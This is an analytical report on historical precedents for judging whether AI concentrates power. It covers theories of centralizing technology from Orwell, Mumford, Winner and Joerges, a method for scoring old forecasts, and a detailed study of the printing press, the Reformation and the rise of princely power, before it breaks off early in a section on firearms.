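# Printing, firearms, radio, nuclear weapons, computers and the internet as precedents for judging whether AI concentrates power

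## What it means to call a technology centralizing or decentralizing

People have long sorted technologies by how they affect the distribution of power. A centralizing technology gathers power into fewer hands, and a decentralizing one spreads it among more. Power is the ability of a person, group or state to get its way against the resistance of others. Writers commonly call the printing press and the internet decentralizing and nuclear weapons centralizing. They have disagreed about radio and computers, and now disagree about artificial intelligence.

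In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, George Orwell proposed a general rule about weapons. Ages whose dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend toward despotism, and when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical" and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades "inherently democratic". He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody has an answer to it, and he accepted that exceptions to the rule could be found.

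His reasoning was based on how hard weapons are to make. Workshops almost anywhere could produce a musket, and Orwell thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still make it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes with success. After the rifle, he wrote, every advance in weaponry had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. Military history offers evidence for and against the rule. It is appealing because it bases a political forecast on the cost and difficulty of making something, which an engineer could look up.

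Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, applied a similar division to all production. His *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics were small-scale methods that relied on human skill and animal energy, and the craftsman or farmer using them controlled them. They could not achieve very much, but they required little, many people practised them, and they recovered well from disaster. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined writing, mathematics, irrigation and forced labour to create machines whose parts were people: the work army, the military army and the bureaucracy.

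Those early machines were vulnerable because their human parts could disobey. A lost message or a missing link in the chain of command made the whole machine fail. Farming villages resisted absorption, and even Rome left them a good deal of local autonomy once it had collected its taxes. In 1964 Mumford was alarmed that automation had removed this vulnerability by replacing people who might have purposes of their own. He also noticed that a society can share out goods while taking decisions away from people. Modern industry offers nearly everyone food, transport and education on condition that they take what the system supplies, a bargain he called a "magnificent bribe". So the number of people who own or enjoy a product is poor evidence of who has power.

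Mumford's scheme is harder to use than Orwell's. He traced the danger to human compulsions older than the wheel rather than to any specific invention. He also made centralized political control part of his definition of authoritarian technics, so the two go together by definition.

### Winner's argument and the Long Island bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined how a technology could have political properties. He observed that enthusiasts and critics both attribute political effects to technologies. Enthusiasts had called the factory system, the car, the telephone, television and nuclear power democratizing forces, while the environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote in 1977 that more nuclear plants "must lead society toward authoritarianism". Winner rejected technological determinism, the view that technologies shape social arrangements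 largely regardless of what people choose. He was equally dissatisfied with the standard reply that only the surrounding society matters, because it gives people no reason to examine the technology itself. By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements.

Winner first argued that choosing one design over another can settle a dispute, sometimes before anyone uses the thing being built. His best-known example is about two hundred overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York. Robert Moses, the official who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, when buses were twelve feet tall. Drawing on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner concluded that Moses meant to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by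 public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach.

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000, while he was fighting the iron moulders' union. Unskilled men ran the machines, which produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time he had used them to destroy the union.

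A technology can centralize an industry without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s on. It cost more than $50,000 and cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and the 600 grew substantially more tomatoes. By the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone. Winner accepted that no one had plotted this. These declines alone do not prove that the harvester was responsible, but its price is a possible reason, since a small farm could not spread $50,000 over enough tons. Winner concluded that people have the most choice when a technology first arrives, before money, equipment and habits become tied to the early decisions.

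All of these could have been built differently. Winner then turned to what he called inherently political technologies, which he thought leave designers little or no such choice. The strong form of the claim is that a technology *requires* a particular arrangement of authority. Friedrich Engels made this claim in 1872 against anarchists who hoped to abolish authority. He argued that cotton mills, railways and ships would need obedience even after a revolution, because the work has to keep time with the steam engine. Winner's own example was the atomic bomb, whose destructive power, he argued, makes a rigid chain of command a practical necessity under any kind of ruler.

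The weaker claim is that a technology is *strongly compatible* with an arrangement of authority without requiring it. Advocates of solar power in the 1970s thought it suited a democratic society better than coal or uranium did, because local communities could understand and run small, dispersed equipment, but they did not think it made a country democratic. Winner doubted that solar power inherently favored democracy even to this extent, and expected the result to depend on the particular hardware and institutions. The business historian Alfred Chandler had concluded that railways could not run safely without a hierarchy of salaried managers. Winner agreed that large industrial systems are highly compatible with hierarchy but left open whether they require it, since the answer depends partly on which measures people are willing to call necessary.

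Winner also distinguished between how authority is arranged inside a technical system and how it is arranged in the society around it. A country can keep a strict chain of command for its bombs and still hold elections, although he warned that democracies have to work to stop the habits of that command from spreading into their politics. Hayes's claim about nuclear power concerned society at large, so it needs an explanation of how reactors would affect life outside the plants. Winner found one in a 1975 legal study by Russell Ayres: if reactors ran on recycled plutonium, thieves might steal some, and governments would come under pressure to vet workers, tap telephones and recruit informers.

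Nineteen years later, the German sociologist Bernward Joerges re-examined the bridges in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999). He pointed out that American parkways banned buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles. The ban dated from the days of horses, and the only exception he knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Higher bridges on Long Island would therefore not have let buses onto the parkways. People could also reach the shore by a dense network of ordinary roads that ran beside and across the parkways. Caro's evidence for the motive consisted of two conversations, one with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro and one with a regional planner, almost half a century after the event.

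Later evidence on the motive again gives Caro some support. Thomas Campanella, a Cornell historian of city planning who had long doubted the story, measured 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and 20 on other parkways of the period. Those on the Southern State were substantially lower, according to History News Network's *Fact Check*, an abridged *Washington Post* article. The same article quotes the Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson, who still thinks Caro is wrong. Jackson cites the landscape architect in charge of the design, who attributed the height to cost.

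In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) wrote that Robert Moses's intentions played no significant part in his case. He located power in authorization (who owns the road, who may use it, and who can change the rule) rather than in the shape of a thing. He noted that Black New Yorkers could physically reach the Long Island beaches by many routes, yet Jones Beach stayed white. Moses himself wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent one-way fare deterred low-income families.

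Winner's best-known example therefore does not show that the low bridges did the excluding. Raising two hundred bridges would still be much harder than repealing a ban on buses, which a parks commissioner can do with a signature. Much of the rest of Winner's argument stands. The harvester had its effect through its price, and the moulding machines had theirs through an employer's right to replace his men, which fits Joerges's emphasis on rights rather well.

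The argument that some technologies are inherently political does not depend on the bridge example, and Joerges gave it little more than a footnote. His general point does limit the argument, because the physics of a bomb does not determine who commands it. But the physics does explain why whoever commands it restricts control to a small group. The argument therefore still supports a modest claim, that some technologies need or favour a certain arrangement of authority among the people who run them. Whether that arrangement spreads to everyone else depends on rights and institutions, so a claim that it will spread needs separate evidence.

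### Why the bare label is ambiguous

Calling a technology decentralizing is incomplete without saying whose power has shrunk, and relative to whom. Orwell's short essay considers at least three balances of power: between the state and the individual, between great states and small ones, and between industrial countries and the rest. He thought the musket shifted all of them toward the weaker side. But he expected the atomic bomb to put the states that owned it on an equal footing with one another while leaving their subjects no power to revolt. If he was right, the same weapon would decentralize power among those states and centralize it within each of them.

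Anyone who calls a technology centralizing or decentralizing needs to name the relation of power, meaning the two parties whose balance is in question, such as ruler and subjects, church and prince, state and state, or managers and staff. A technology is centralizing within that relation when its spread leaves fewer actors able to decide or coerce, and decentralizing when it leaves more actors able to decide, refuse or resist. The same technology can weaken one ruler and strengthen another without contradiction, because the two effects concern different pairs.

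The labels can also confuse physical layout with control. Engineers call a network decentralized when it has no single hub, but this may have no bearing on who controls it. The labels are still used loosely. Noll (2025), in *Centralization vs Decentralization*, describes the internet and the personal computer as decentralized and the cloud, with its large data centres, as centralized, though people reach the cloud over the internet. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) more carefully treats centralized infrastructure and centralized political control as separate problems of the internet that reinforce each other, and asks what exactly the advocates of decentralization want to decentralize.

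Whether a technology centralizes or decentralizes can also change over time. A scholar of American scenic roads told Joerges that the early parkways served light carriages and kept out heavy wagons and, with rare exceptions, horse-drawn omnibuses. The ban on commercial traffic remained, but by the 1920s working people could buy a cheap or second-hand car, and some historians argue that this made the parkways vastly more democratic. Orwell described a change in the opposite direction. People had once said that the aeroplane "abolished frontiers", but Orwell thought frontiers became impassable only when the aeroplane became a serious weapon.

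Judging whether a technology centralizes or decentralizes power requires a horizon, the length of time after wide adoption at which someone checks the result. Horizons of about 20 and about 100 years are both useful. After 20 years, many of the forecasters would still be alive. After 100, laws, rival inventions and new habits have had time to develop around the technology, but it is much harder to attribute any change to one invention. Computers and the internet have not yet reached the 100-year horizon.

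### Three causes that people run together

Orwell attributed a technology's effect on the distribution of power to the cost of the tool. That cost has two parts, the price of owning the tool and the price of the factory that makes it. Most of Orwell's examples are high in both or low in both, but a tool can be cheap to own and need a very expensive factory. Its many owners then depend on its few makers for replacements and supplies.

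The number of people who must cooperate is a separate cause, and it works in two directions. Managers gain authority over the people they coordinate, but they also come to depend on them. Engels saw the need for obedience in a cotton mill full of workers, while Mumford saw that the armies of labourers under the early kings could refuse. *Winner's techne and politeia, 22 years later* (Lippard, 2010) quotes a list from Winner's 1986 book of ways in which technology concentrates control, one of which is that new devices tend to raise the most efficient size of an organization. The staff of a larger organization may still have power over it, depending on whether they can withhold their work and how quickly others could replace them. McCormick's skilled moulders had that kind of power, and he was willing to pay for bad castings to end it.

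The remaining cause is control of a bottleneck, a point that every user has to pass and that somebody can close, such as a licence, a factory, a fuel supply or a central exchange. Joerges's point about authorization applies here, because a bottleneck gives power to whoever has the right to open and close it. That power also depends on whether users can find a way round. Many retellings of the bridge story wrongly present the parkways as the only roads to the beach. Orwell's rifles were hard to control through a bottleneck because many countries made them and they were easy to smuggle.

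The tomato harvester shows why it helps to separate the causes of centralization. If its price had fallen by 90%, small growers could have bought one and stayed in business, so cost would no longer have favoured large growers over small ones. The pickers would still have lost their work, because the machine would have replaced their hands at any price. And if a single firm had held the patent, it could have dictated terms to growers of every size. Whether the harvester is centralizing therefore depends on which two groups are compared, and the cause is different for each pair.

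### How to score a forecast

This report applies the same procedure to printing, firearms, radio, nuclear weapons, computers and the internet. It considers only forecasts of a technology's effect on power made within about fifty years of the technology's first wide use. For each forecast, it records who made it and when, which power relation it concerned, and its time horizon. When the forecaster gave no horizon, the report scores the forecast at about 20 years and again at about 100, if enough time has passed.

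The wording also matters, because stories change as people repeat them. Joerges opens with a 1994 German journal article that cites Winner for the claim that New Yorkers had no other way to reach the beaches, though Winner had made no such claim.

Each forecast then gets one of four marks for each relation and horizon:

- **Right:** the balance moved as the forecaster said it would, and historians or economists credit the technology with at least part of the movement.
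- **Wrong:** the balance stayed where it was or moved the other way.
- **Partly right:** the balance moved as forecast in some countries or for some of the people concerned, and did not for others.
- **Too vague to score:** nobody could name a result that would have contradicted the forecast.

Many grand claims get the last mark, too vague to score. The historian Daniel Boorstin, whom Winner quotes, credited television in 1978 with the power "to create a whole new democratic world", and it is hard to think of evidence that would count against that claim. Conditional warnings are harder to score. Mumford insisted that he was describing what might happen if people did not change course, not predicting that it would. A warning like his can be scored only if people carried on as before. If they changed course, no result can test it, so it belongs with the forecasts that are too vague to score.

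After marking a forecast, the scorer compares the forecaster's reasoning with the cause that later research identifies. Forecasters usually gave a reason, which usually involved cost, cooperation or a bottleneck. A forecast that was right for the wrong reason may have been lucky, and it gives little ground for trusting the same reasoning about another technology. A forecast can also be wrong because something stronger outweighed a mechanism it correctly identified.

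Suppose villagers must grind their grain at their lord's mill and pay him a fee. A workshop starts selling hand mills. Ten years later, a schoolteacher writes that hand mills are so cheap that every household will own one, and that the lord will lose his hold over the villagers within a generation. In this forecast, the relation is between the lord and the villagers, the horizon is roughly 20 years, and the mechanism is the cost of the tool. By the end of that period, the villagers have stopped paying and the lord cannot make them, so the forecast is right.

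Then historians look at the household inventories and find that few families ever bought a mill. Most villages had clubbed together for one, and that was enough, because the lord's power had rested on owning the only place to grind. The schoolteacher's explanation was at best half right. The low price of mills helped, but the end of the lord's monopoly mattered more.

A century later, the lords are gone, and one company sells the only millstones that fit. The villagers resent its price as much as they resented the old fee. The schoolteacher's mark stays the same because the forecast was about lords, not suppliers. If the schoolteacher had written only that hand mills decentralize power, nobody could say whether the company's rise proved the forecast wrong.

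## The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in Mainz, Germany, began printing with movable metal type around 1450. Within twenty years printers, most of them German, had opened shops in Strasbourg, Cologne, Basel, Augsburg, Nuremberg and Rome. Venice did not get its first press until 1469, but it soon published more than any of these cities. By 1500 Venetian printers had published more than 4,000 editions, 13 to 14% of all the books that had appeared in Europe, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*.

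Printed books were cheap to buy, but a printer had to pay for type, paper and labour before he sold any copies, and most printers failed. Of the hundred or so printing houses that operated in Venice up to 1490, only ten lasted until the end of the century. Many people could therefore buy books, but a much smaller group produced them, and a ruler could hope to find and supervise that group.

### What contemporaries expected

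In a Latin address written between August 1473 and December 1474, Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar on the Venetian island of Murano, asked the Doge to ban the press. He attacked printing again in an Italian poem about twenty years later. He had copied manuscripts for most of his life, and he resented the foreigners who were putting scribes out of work. He also argued that printers competed fiercely and cared only for profit, so they rushed out texts full of mistakes and sold erotic verse to anyone who would pay.

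Filippo's greatest fear concerned religion. While Bibles were scarce and in Latin, ordinary people depended on priests to tell them what scripture meant. Now that crude Italian translations were on sale, he thought, even the most ignorant would feel able to interpret God's words for themselves, and honest folk would stray from orthodoxy. He was in effect predicting that the clergy would lose power over the laity, because cheap books would let people read scripture without a priest.

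Other churchmen were delighted. Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, bishop of Aleria, called printing a "holy art" in 1468 and said that even the poorest could now build a library. The Franciscan preacher Bernardino da Feltre thought God had shed so much light through print that nobody still had an excuse for sin. Bussi and Filippo both expected books to reach people who had never owned any, but they disagreed about whether to welcome it.

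The papacy was an early user of the printing press. While Gutenberg was still finishing his Bible, his shop printed indulgences, certificates of spiritual pardon that Pope Nicholas V offered to people who gave money for a crusade. In *Print and Power in Early Modern Europe (1500–1800)*, edited by Lamal, Cumby and Helmers (2021), the historian Margaret Meserve counted 231 editions that printers outside Rome produced in the name of Sixtus IV, pope from 1471 to 1484, mostly because local clergy ordered them. Sixtus also used print against Lorenzo de' Medici. In 1478 he backed a plot to murder Lorenzo and his brother, who dominated Florence, and he excommunicated Lorenzo when he survived. Printers issued the sentence within five days of its posting on the doors of St Peter's, and Sixtus told an ally that the printed text would show the whole world he was in the right.

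His nephew Julius II went much further. Between 1503 and 1513, printers issued some 75 editions of his bulls (formal papal letters) on political quarrels, turning dense sheets of parchment into pamphlets with a title page and the pope's coat of arms. His 1509 threat against Venice went through at least fourteen editions, some of them in German, French and Italian. But the Venetians, a group of rebel cardinals and the French bishops all ignored the printed warnings they received.

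The Church therefore had experience with print when Martin Luther, a theologian at Wittenberg in Saxony, challenged it in 1517. Printers across northern Europe reprinted the papal bull against him at least eleven times, and Luther burned his copy. Meserve suggests that the reformers' early advantage may have come from a more persuasive message rather than greater skill with the press.

### Licences and bans

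In 1487 Pope Innocent VIII issued the bull *Inter multiplices*, which ordered printers to get approval from church authorities before publishing. He thought the press could be very useful or very harmful, depending on whether it spread sound books or bad ones. Alexander VI repeated the order for several German provinces in 1501, and Leo X extended it to the whole Church in 1515. From about 1560 until 1966, Rome maintained the Index, a list of books that Catholics were forbidden to print or read.

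Catholic and Protestant towns also censored printing. Cologne began censoring books in 1487, according to the University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, and Strasbourg banned a satire of Luther in 1522. Cities that had joined the Reformation were soon censoring Catholic tracts.

Printers often wanted regulation. They petitioned rulers for privileges, which were exclusive rights to print a particular work, because rivals could otherwise pirate it. Some of the control over early print therefore grew out of a bargain in which the printer gained protection and the ruler gained leverage over the printer, who could lose that protection.

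Censorship worked badly where authority was divided, as it sometimes was within a single palace. In 1676 the English Privy Council arrested Anthony Lawrence, bookseller to Charles II's Catholic queen, Catherine of Braganza, for printing an English translation of the Mass. Lawrence produced a warrant from the queen's lord chamberlain for nine hundred copies. The chamberlain, who was also the Portuguese ambassador, told the Council that he could not answer its questions without permission from his own king. The historian Chelsea Reutcke, who describes the case in the same volume as Meserve, found that booksellers also hid forbidden books at the queen's residence.

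### Protestant prophecy and Bacon's hindsight

Protestants came to see the press as a sign of divine favour. Johann Sleidan, a sixteenth-century historian of the Reformation, took its invention in Germany as proof that God had chosen the Germans for a special mission. John Foxe, the English chronicler of Protestant martyrs, wrote in the 1570 edition of his *Acts and Monuments* that every press was a fort set against the pope's castle of Sant'Angelo in Rome. He argued that either the pope must abolish knowledge and printing, or "printing must at length root him out".

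Foxe was writing about ninety years after printing had become common across western Europe. Much of Germany, along with England and Scotland, had already broken with Rome, so he was extending a trend he could see. In 1620 Francis Bacon, Lord Chancellor of England, named printing, gunpowder and the compass as the three inventions that had changed the state of the whole world. He had 170 years of evidence, so his remark was a historical judgement rather than a forecast, and he did not say whose power had grown or shrunk.

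### Did presses make cities Protestant?

Luther's thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, but historians disagree about how much the press mattered. A. G. Dickens called Lutheranism a child of the printed book from the first, while Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in their history of the book, dismissed a similar thesis as "ridiculous". The effect of printing is hard to isolate because cities with presses also differed from other cities in size, wealth, literacy and independence, any of which could have made a city receptive to Luther even without printing.

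The economist Jared Rubin tried to isolate the effect of the press on the spread of Protestantism. His main result, published in *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), is that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. According to the working paper (Rubin 2012), he recorded whether each city in western and central Europe had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. He then adjusted for population, access to water, trading links, whether the city had a bishop or a university, whether it governed itself, its region, and its distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a second reform movement.

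In the raw figures, cities with presses were less likely to turn Protestant. Larger cities attracted printers but were slower to convert, other things being equal. After adjustments, however, having a press was associated with a higher chance of a city being Protestant, by 9.4 percentage points in 1560 and 11 points in 1600. There was no clear effect in 1530, which is odd because pamphlets should have mattered most at the start.

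Rubin suspected that his adjustments had missed the influence of the clergy. The Church employed most of the literate people in Europe and was one of the printers' best early customers, so towns full of clergy would have attracted presses and also resisted Luther, which would hide part of the effect he was looking for. He needed a reason for having a press that had nothing to do with a town's religion, and he chose its distance from Mainz. The first printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and partners, and a small group kept the mix of metals used to cast type secret. Printing therefore spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, and towns nearby were more likely to get a press.

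Rubin first used a city's distance to Mainz and its other characteristics to predict whether it would have a press. He then tested whether cities predicted to have a press were more likely to be Protestant. He estimates that having a press by 1500 raised the probability that a city was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. He attributes the decline in the effect to politics, the Catholic counter-offensive and the arrival of presses in more towns.

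All of this assumes that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. Rubin found that distance did not predict which towns had bishops, governed themselves, belonged to the Hanseatic trading league or were growing fast. But Mainz lies in the middle of the German lands where the Reformation took off, and no set of checks can rule out every other advantage of being close by. An alternative statistical method gave weaker results, and the estimate for 1600 became slightly negative, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The figures also describe only regions where some cities converted and others did not, so Italy and Spain do not affect them. Venice stayed Catholic despite having more presses than any other city in Europe. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size, and the jump from 9 points to 44 in the estimate for 1560 is a reason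 for caution about the larger number.

*A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner et al.) argues that spillovers between late medieval technologies helped upset the political order through the Reformation. If so, some of the press's apparent influence came from skills that certain towns had before Gutenberg.

Books were expensive to transport and had no copyright protection, so a text usually spread when local printers reprinted it. Luther's supporters wrote pamphlets of about eight pages, short enough to hide and plain enough to read aloud to people who could not read. A small group of literate preachers then repeated the argument in sermons, and in many cities the council or the prince allowed this because they found it useful. Among German-speaking cities, 43% of those that had printed a religious pamphlet before 1530 became Protestant, compared with 30% of the rest, although a gap of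 that size could be due to chance.

### Competition among printers

Having a press in town may have mattered less than having several. The economists Dittmar and Seabold gathered records of more than 295,000 publications from over 200 European cities between 1454 and 1600 for *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), a preliminary draft. They classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic by the language their authors used, and identified the printing firms from inscriptions in the books and biographical records.

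Close to 40% of printing cities had only one firm, and almost 20% had two. A full set of equipment in the mid-sixteenth century cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, and firms often agreed not to compete. Because the number of printers could also reflect local demand for controversial books, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of working printers to find changes that demand had not caused. When a printer died, his arrangements with rivals tended to break down, and newcomers moved in quickly.

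Protestant works spread most in cities where printing was more competitive in 1517. The comparison uses competition from before Luther's ideas reached the market because some cities restricted religious printing once they saw what it could do. Cities with more Protestant printing in the early Reformation were also more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation. Those laws set up public education and changed who ran local institutions, so the effect went beyond people's beliefs.

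A city's only printer is a bottleneck. The council has one man to threaten or reward, and he has little reason to risk his privileges for a new author. If the city has five printers, a manuscript that one refuses may make money for another. Filippo de Strata, who had seen the trade in Venice, thought that competition and greed would make printers publish anything. He was thinking of Ovid's love poems, but he was partly right.

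### How secular lords gained

The Reformation weakened the Catholic Church's hold over princes, and the princes took much of what it lost. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) studies what happened to wealth, careers and buildings in the German lands. It treats religious approval as something rulers received in an exchange. A prince needed his subjects to believe that he ruled rightfully, and before 1517 only the Church could give him that legitimacy. It demanded much in return, and princes granted it land, tax exemptions and a share of political power.

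Protestant preachers offered princes an alternative to the Catholic Church's approval. They needed princes' protection and were willing to let them take control of church property in return. The Catholic Church could not easily match this offer without contradicting its own doctrine. Its approval also mattered less now that princes could get approval elsewhere, so Catholic rulers could bargain harder too. Lords in both Catholic and Protestant territories took wealth from the Church, especially in Protestant territories, where they closed monasteries and kept the proceeds.

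Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman then traced where people and money went. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took secular jobs, especially in administration, rather than becoming priests or monks. Students at those universities moved from theology toward law and the arts, which prepared them for government posts. In records from more than 2,000 German towns, new construction shifted from churches to secular buildings just after 1517, with the growth in palaces and administrative buildings. Their 2017 working paper shows no matching rise in military construction up to 1600, so the lords were not simply spending the money on religious war.

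Before the Reformation, the territories that later turned Protestant were not diverging from the others in their students' degrees, their graduates' careers or their buildings. This suggests that they were not already becoming more secular than the rest. The results are much the same for small towns alone, and for territories that changed religion because an unexpected succession brought in a new ruler. Together, these findings are good evidence that the Reformation enriched the lords.

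Cantoni and colleagues measured religion, not presses, so their study is only indirect evidence that printing helped move wealth from the Church to princes. Linking printing to that transfer also requires Rubin's finding that cities with presses were more likely to become Protestant, and the two studies fit together loosely. Rubin studied cities, some of which governed themselves, while Cantoni and colleagues mostly compared territories whose lords chose the religion, and a lord could turn Protestant without a press nearby. Most likely, print helped a rival to the Church survive and spread, which earlier reformers such as the Hussites of Bohemia had not managed on the same scale, and princes then decided how much Church wealth to take. Printing decentralized power between Church and princes, since it left more rulers able to refuse the pope. Inside a Protestant territory, however, the prince's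 subjects faced a richer lord with more officials, and the Church had less wealth with which to oppose him.

### The Ottoman Empire and China

Ottoman sultans adopted European guns quickly but did not authorize printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until the eighteenth century. Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born official, received permission in 1727 on condition that he not print religious books. Jewish and Armenian printers had worked in Istanbul in their own scripts long before that, so the equipment and skill were available.

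Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, also attributed the Ottoman delay in allowing printing to rulers' need for religious approval. The sultans relied on Muslim religious scholars to tell people that their rule was lawful, which made taxes easier to collect. Mass printing would have weakened the scholars' control of religious knowledge and made their approval less valuable to the sultan. European kings already depended less on the pope by 1450, so they had little reason to stop the press. On this account, the sultans allowed printing once they had found other sources of support.

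This explanation assumes that the sultans held printing back, but historians dispute how far they did. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) found no firm evidence for the bans that many writers attribute to two sultans in 1485 and 1515. Perhaps few readers wanted printed books, because type reproduced Arabic script badly and skilled copyists were plentiful. Either way, the press had little effect on the sultan's authority for nearly three centuries, because hardly anyone used it to print in the language of government.

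China is a harder case for predicting a technology's effect on power from its cost. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the eighth century, about 700 years before Gutenberg, and one of them tried movable type in the eleventh. Block printing needed no expensive metal type. A carver could work almost anywhere, and a publisher could store the blocks and print a few more copies whenever buyers appeared. From the cost of the tools alone, one would expect Chinese printing to have spread power more widely than Gutenberg's did.

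The Chinese state used printing to its advantage. In the tenth century, officials printed an approved version of the Confucian classics, which candidates studied for the examinations through which emperors chose their officials. Cheaper books allowed more families to compete, but the emperor still controlled the posts and the syllabus. Commercial publishing later loosened this control. Kai-Wing Chow, in *Publishing, Culture, and Power in Early Modern China* (2004), argues that by the early seventeenth century publishers and independent critics were selling commentaries that challenged the official reading of the classics.

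Luther had several nearby princes who could profit by protecting him, but those critics had none. China usually had one emperor and no separate church rich enough to be worth seizing, so a local ruler had much less to gain from supporting a printed challenge to official doctrine. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the three regions differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

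### Eisenstein and Johns

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for the press as a cause in its own right, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that, besides multiplying books, printing preserved texts that might have been lost and gave scattered readers identical copies to compare and correct. Scribes added mistakes with each new copy, whereas hundreds of people saw the same printed mistake and somebody noticed, as happened with the English Bible of 1631 that left "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Eisenstein also thought that print allowed people to support distant causes in private, without a leader in their own parish.

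Adrian Johns, a British historian of science, disputed Eisenstein's view that the press itself made texts reliable in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), and the two debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Early readers could not assume that two copies matched or that the named author had written the book, and piracy was common. Johns argued that printers, booksellers and guilds made print trustworthy over many decades by keeping registers, guarding their reputations and punishing cheats.

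The early evidence on accuracy favours Johns. Filippo's complaint about mistakes was largely fair. A very bad edition of Ovid, printed in Bologna in 1471, became the accepted one because it came first, while a far better edition printed in Rome a few months later was forgotten. But printing could have had a large effect on the Reformation without accurate texts, because a pamphlet against the pope worked well enough with misprints if it was cheap and arrived quickly. Printers had produced eight or nine million books by 1500, perhaps more than scribes had produced in the previous thousand years.

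Johns's point matters more for the question of control, because the people who made print reliable could also censor it. In 1557 the English crown gave London's guild of printers and booksellers, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly on printing, and the company's officers searched shops for illegal books as well as pirated ones.

Lamal and colleagues describe early print as an agent of power at least as much as an agent of change. They cite research finding that politicians and their dependants were behind many of the pamphlets of the English civil wars, and that some seventeenth-century German newspapers survived only with a local ruler's approval. They are probably right that print served established authority more often than it attacked it, but how often print served each side is a poor measure of its effect. Julius II's printed threats circulated widely and changed very little, while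 a few years of Luther's pamphlets changed a great deal.

### Scoring the forecasts

Printing was in use almost everywhere in western Europe by 1480, so the two dates for judging these forecasts are about 1500 and about 1580.

Bussi's hope that the poorest could own a library was partly a forecast about prices, and a good one. Rubin reports that book prices fell by around 85%, and that cheaper paper and oil-based ink contributed as well as the press. But Bussi did not say that anyone would gain power over anyone else, so his hope is too vague to score as a forecast about power. Bernardino's forecast is even vaguer.

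Filippo's forecast had not come true by 1500. Cheap Bibles had been on sale for a generation, but the laity were still Catholic and the Church was among the printers' best customers. By 1580 the forecast had partly come true. Large parts of northern Europe had left the Church, and researchers attribute some of this to printing. Venice, his own city, had the most presses but stayed Catholic. His reasoning was also partly right. He understood that printers would sell whatever made money, and Dittmar and Seabold found that competition among printers helped spread Protestant books. But he expected ignorant people to go astray by reading the Bible on their own, and in most cities educated preachers led them. Many of those who left the old clergy soon had a new one, backed by a city council with its own censors.

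Innocent VIII's bull warned that printing would damage the faith if nobody supervised it. This was also wrong in 1500 and partly right by 1580. In most German cities printers worked almost free of regulation until the 1520s, so the warning could be fairly tested there, and it came true. In Italy and Spain the authorities later acted on the warning, so it is impossible to know what unsupervised printing would have done there. Cologne offers some evidence that supervision worked, since it was a major printing centre, had censored books since 1487, and remained Catholic. But its university was also hostile to Luther, which may explain the outcome.

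None of these writers foresaw that princes would be among the main winners. They were thinking about priests and readers, or the pope and his critics, but the largest transfer of wealth went to princes.

Foxe wrote too late to count as a contemporary forecaster under the fifty-year limit. In 1570 he predicted that the pope would have to abolish printing or fall. He was wrong after 20 years and after 100, since in 1670 there was still a pope and Catholic Europe had plenty of presses. By the time Foxe wrote, the popes had already settled on licensing other people's books and printing their own. Antonio Blado was signing himself as printer to the papal government in 1535.

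## Firearms and mass armies

Rulers who tried to restrain the printing press competed to buy guns. Cannon changed European sieges in the fifteenth century, and infantry with muskets dominated European battlefields by the late seventeenth. In the 1860s armies began replacing muzzle-loading guns with rifles that loaded from the rear, at about the time they learned to move by rail. Tanks and military aircraft followed in the First World War. These three waves differed in how many soldiers a ruler needed and how easily he could put down a revolt, so a judgment about whether muskets concentrated power may not hold for tanks.

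### Cannon and muskets

Cannon shifted power from nobles to kings. A lord behind stone walls could defy his king when a siege took months. The sociologist Michael Mann observed that early artillery strengthened the crown by making medieval castles obsolete. According to Hariri and Wingender's *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (2025), the historian William McNeill made the same argument about Safavid Persia and Japan. A king could usually afford more cannon than a baron, so fewer people inside a kingdom could resist him.

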